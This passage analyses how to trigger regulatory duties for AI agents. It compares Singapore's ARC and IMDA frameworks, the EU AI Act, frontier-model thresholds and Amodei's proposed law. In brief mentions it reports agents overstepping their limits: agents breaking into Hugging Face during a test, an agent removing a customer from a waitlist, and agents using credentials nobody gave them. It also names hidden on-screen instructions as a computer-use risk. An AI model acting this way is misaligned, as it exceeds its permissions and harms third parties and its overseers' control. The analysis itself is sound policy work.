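The Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework, from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, is the most literal attempt to turn capabilities into duties. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) lists 13 capabilities, including planning, delegating to other agents, business transactions, computer use and running code. The framework links each capability to its own risks, and each risk to recommended controls. Other risks come from an agent's components, such as its memory, or from the design of the whole system, and these apply even to simple agents.

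GovTech Singapore's *Introducing the ARC Framework* defines a capability as an action together with the tool or resource that enables it. Under this definition, an agent with a search tool but no network connection lacks the capability to search. A capability in this sense is closer to an agent's action space than to what its model can do, and an organisation can remove one by removing a tool.

An organisation applies the framework in four steps:

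1. Developers list the system's capabilities. If one agent in a group can make payments, the whole group has that capability, according to GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers*.
2. They look up the risks that come with each capability, component and design choice.
3. They rate each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood, and keep those that reach the organisation's minimum on both.
4. They adopt or adapt the controls for the remaining risks. Some controls are mandatory, some are standard, and the framework recommends others only for high-risk systems.

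Khoo and colleagues apply this method to two hypothetical agents. The first is a research assistant that searches the web. It starts with 38 risks, of which 10 pass the minimum ratings, and these lead to 17 controls. The second writes and deploys web apps, and 25 of its 48 risks pass. More pass partly because this agent has more capabilities and partly because its owner set a lower minimum for likelihood, 3 instead of 4.

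Setting separate minimums for impact and likelihood can exclude the wrong risks. The research assistant's owner requires at least 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. This excludes a risk with a catastrophic impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3 but keeps one with an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 4, even though the first scores higher when the ratings are multiplied (15 against 12). An organisation that worries about rare disasters should keep every risk with an impact of 5, however unlikely it seems.

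The list of capabilities also omits moving physical objects, so a hospital robot would enter the assessment only as a device that the agent controls through a tool. The draft list names hidden instructions on the screen and exposure of sensitive data as the risks specific to computer use. But an agent with a browser can also buy things, so a developer who lists only the agent's intended functions might leave out business transactions and the controls on unauthorised payments that come with them.

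Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested ARC empirically and that combinations of capabilities can leave risks even after all the controls are in place. Even so, developers can use ARC immediately, unlike most frameworks. It is probably better suited to an organisation's internal rules than to law, because the organisation rates its own risks and chooses its own minimums.

### Impact and likelihood in Singapore's model framework

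The model framework for agents from Singapore's IMDA asks organisations to assess impact and likelihood separately, and gives them factors to consider instead of a list of capabilities. It lists five factors for impact: the domain, access to sensitive data, access to external systems, whether the agent can change things or only read them, and whether people can reverse its actions. Likelihood depends on autonomy, the complexity of the task and external systems. External systems appear in both lists because an agent can leak data to them and receive malicious instructions from them.

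Separating likelihood from impact helps an organisation choose a remedy. Suppose an agent places 1,000 orders a week, 1% of them are wrong, and each wrong order costs $500. The expected loss is $5,000 a week. If the company reduces the likelihood of errors by making the agent follow a fixed procedure, and this halves them, the loss falls to $2,500. If it instead reduces their impact by delaying each order by an hour, and staff cancel 80% of the wrong ones in time, the loss falls to $1,000. The company can also use both remedies together.

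*Towards Agentic AI Governance* points out that this framework, unlike the EU AI Act, doesn't sort systems into risk tiers. No combination of factors automatically requires a particular control or prohibits a use. The organisation decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Version 1.5 moved somewhat closer to ARC by adding guidance on selecting controls for each category of risk, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

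A newer industry proposal, the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), also sets rules for each deployment. It recommends an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, which turns company policy into a mandate for that deployment. A company that used the same agent in payroll and in its staff canteen would write two profiles. This suits agents well because their risks depend heavily on where they work, but the company is still authorizing its own use of the agent.

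### Intended use in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies a system as high-risk based on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider describes in instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A simple program that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk, even though a more capable agent that orders stationery is not. A system in a listed area can be exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people.

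This approach is harder to apply to a general-purpose agent because its provider may describe it as useful for almost anything. Under draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose will include those uses, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise, for example if a company forbids recruitment in its terms but shows the agent choosing between job applicants in a promotional video.

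This closes a loophole, but it gives providers an incentive to avoid the strictest duties by describing their agents narrowly and repeating the exclusions everywhere, without making the agents any less able to do the excluded work. Customers may then use the agents for that work anyway. Under Article 25, a customer that changes a system's purpose and so makes it high-risk can take on the provider's duties. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, describes this risk for companies that use tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. A small recruitment agency, for example, could become responsible for technical documentation about an agent whose inner workings it has never seen.

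The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the final version is due by the end of 2026. The Commission can add uses to the Act's list and must review the list every year. This lets it respond to new kinds of work, but only by adding uses rather than capabilities.

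### Model capabilities and companies' own thresholds

Under the Code of Practice, the provider of a model that counts as one of the most advanced has to assess the Code's four specified risks, whatever customers plan to do with the model. An annex to the Code lists capabilities that can contribute to such risks, including long-horizon planning, learning new tasks, using tools and controlling physical systems. Providers also have to define risk tiers in terms of capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. They have a good deal of freedom over where to set the boundaries between tiers.

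Several developers had already set capability thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set two for a model's ability to improve AI. A model reaches the first, "High", if its effect, relative to 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. One sign that a model has reached the second, "Critical", is that for several months in a row it lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. At that point OpenAI would stop further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 policy set its threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company.

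Automated AI research needs a capability trigger more than almost any other capability. A model that speeds up AI research may harm nobody directly, but it can shorten the time developers and governments have to prepare for every other capability. It can also do this inside one company with no product on sale, so a rule based on intended use would not apply.

The thresholds are hard to apply, though. Reasonable people can disagree about what a mid-career engineer contributes. The company that would have to stop if its model reached a threshold also decides whether the model has reached it, and can rewrite the policy. Company thresholds are useful because they show which capabilities developers consider dangerous, but they are a weak basis for a duty unless someone outside the company can check them.

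### Amodei's proposed law

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to make something like these thresholds law in the United States. In June 2026, he compared frontier models with aeroplanes and proposed regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. His proposal would require tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

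The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with Dario Amodei's essay places duties on frontier developers but doesn't cover the businesses that use their agents. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. A rating and assignment system would stop companies from picking the most lenient evaluator. The government could block risky models, and federal law would override state law only if it was at least as strict.

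*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a stronger law that would also place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training as well as release. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

The waiting period is the most interesting part because it would regulate what a company does with a model before anyone else has it. None of the frameworks above has such a rule. But lawmakers would have to define "much stronger", and a developer could try to avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements instead of one large one. Comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait would prevent this.

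A regulator's power to block a model's release matters as much as what triggers a review. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises another proposal, under which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to test models before release but couldn't block them. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the requirement's effectiveness would depend on the centre's staffing. Since there are roughly five frontier laboratories, the institute suggests that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

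Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The serious argument behind the phrase is that a company that helps write the rules can propose tests it already passes, and that compliance takes a larger share of its smaller competitors' revenue. A compliance cost of $20 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales and 20% for one with $100 million.

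A law that covered only a few frontier developers would spare most small companies that cost, and it would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors. But a fixed threshold would cover more developers as computing gets cheaper, so Congress would have to raise it from time to time. A system for assigning evaluators wouldn't fully answer Sacks either, since someone would still have to decide what counts as passing.

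Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts the proposals for a different reason. Responding to Amodei's September essay, Karpf agrees that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, which is a reason for Congress to write a stricter law without Anthropic's help rather than do nothing. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably to the proposals in September. By December, the reception outside Anthropic was chilly, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

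### The hospital agent under three frameworks

Suppose a supplier sells the hospital's agent for purchasing only, and clearly excludes other uses. Three changes to the agent lead to different duties:

| Change | ARC | EU AI Act | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital lets the agent sign contracts | A new capability, with controls against unauthorised deals and leaked payment credentials | No high-risk duties, because purchasing is not a listed use | Nothing new |
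| The hospital has it assign nurses' shifts based on their past behaviour | Perhaps no new capability, but higher impact ratings | High-risk duties from December 2027, and the hospital may become the provider | Nothing new |
| The supplier switches to a model that is much better at finding software flaws | No new capability if the tools stay the same | No high-risk duties | The model's developer must assess the cyber risk |

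Each framework responds strongly to one change and hardly at all to the others. They assign the work to different organisations, and only the AI Act is binding. The first change could cost the hospital the most money, and no binding AI rule in the table covers it. If the supplier had instead advertised the agent as an assistant for every hospital task, it might count as high-risk under the draft guidelines, even in a hospital that used it only to order gloves.

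### Which trigger to use

Rules based on use focus effort where people can get hurt. The same model might tidy up minutes in one office and reject job applicants in another, and only the second office needs to test it for discrimination. Lawmakers can also rely on regulators who already know hospitals, banks or schools, and nobody has to measure how intelligent a system is. But an agent can do harm while pursuing a harmless goal. The Australian agent was booking a gym class when it took another customer off the waiting list. The OpenAI agents, whose model had no customers, were taking a test when they broke into Hugging Face.

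A capability trigger would have covered that model. It can apply before release and before anyone has been hurt, which is why people who fear irreversible harm prefer it. Cohen and colleagues' proposed ban on advanced long-term planners takes the idea furthest. But capabilities are hard to measure, and estimates of time horizons have become least reliable for the strongest models. A capability may also be harmless if the range of actions available to the agent is small enough. These are good reasons not to make a hospital or a shop test for dangerous capabilities, but they are less persuasive for a few very large developers, who can afford the tests and already run many of them.

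Supporters of regulating autonomy can reply that an agent's ability matters less than whether a person sees its actions before they take effect, which regulators can observe and deployers can change. Osogami's cap on consecutive actions is one rule that targets autonomy. However, a company can satisfy a review requirement by having an employee approve every action without checking it. Regulators can also use autonomy to estimate how likely an error is to go unnoticed, but it is of little use for estimating how bad the error would be.

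Access is the most concrete trigger, because an inspector can read a list of permissions without a theory of intelligence. But the list reveals little about an agent that has access to a whole computer, or one that uses credentials nobody gave it, as happened in the 2026 incidents. A regulator also couldn't keep up with permissions that thousands of businesses change every week. It could instead require a few fixed protections for certain kinds of access, such as a delay or an independent check before an agent makes a large payment.

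In a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan argued for regulating the company that develops frontier AI instead of each model. They suggested triggers such as annual spending on AI research. Models change every few months, while a company's security, internal monitoring and willingness to delay a release last longer and affect every model it builds. Regulating the company also covers models that never go on sale. California's frontier AI law works partly this way, since its most extensive duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Company-level triggers miss small firms that fine-tune downloaded models and hospitals that give agents too many permissions. Spending is also a crude proxy for danger, though it is harder to dispute than a benchmark score.

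These triggers mostly suit different organisations, so the choice between them matters less than it seems from the dispute. Size and capability are reasonable triggers for the duties of developers, who can test models and secure their own systems. Access and reversibility suit deployers, who set the permissions. Use remains the best trigger for duties to people affected by a decision, since a rejected job applicant has the same interest in an explanation however sophisticated the system was.

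When a framework combines triggers, a business may have to work out which of several sets of duties applies. Lawmakers can limit this burden by letting deployers rely on developers' published tests. For example, a shop that uses an agent to answer customers shouldn't have to find out for itself whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

### Whether existing law is enough

Some lawyers and officials would not tie any new duties to agents' capabilities. A business is already responsible for what it sells, pays and promises, and UK regulators have applied consumer law to agents without a new statute. Existing law also doesn't depend on a definition of "agent" that may be out of date in two years. The AI Act shows this risk, since its drafters mainly had fixed-purpose systems in mind.

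This is convincing for ordinary commercial mistakes, such as an agent sending the wrong refund, because the customer knows about the mistake, knows whom to complain to and has a contract. It is much less convincing for harm that builds up inside a developer's own systems, because existing law mostly intervenes after the harm and relies on someone discovering it. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office, while recent assessments suggest that US state laws may be poorly suited to such events. The institute is not sure that the EU rules guarantee a report either.

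### What developers disclose

Whatever triggers a duty, a regulator or customer needs to know what an agent can do and how its developer has tested it. The AI Agent Index, a survey by academic researchers, records how much of this information is public. Its first edition, in 2025, covered 67 agents. About 19% had a published safety policy, and fewer than 10% reported outside safety tests.

The next edition, published by Staufer and colleagues in February 2026, looked more closely at 30 prominent agents. Developers had published no internal safety test results for 25 of them, and there was no information about outside testing for 23. Thirteen agents operated with very high autonomy, but only four of those had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers disclosed much more about what their agents could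 do.

The index covers only what companies publish, so some of these companies may have tested their agents and kept the results private. Many also build on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which come with long safety reports. But a report on the model doesn't cover the tools, memory and permissions that another company has added, and under most of the frameworks above, those additions determine an agent's risk. The survey is also almost a year old. The AI Office has since gained its powers to demand documents from model providers, but it doesn't have to publish what it receives, and a hospital choosing between two purchasing agents would still have to ask each supplier for its test results.
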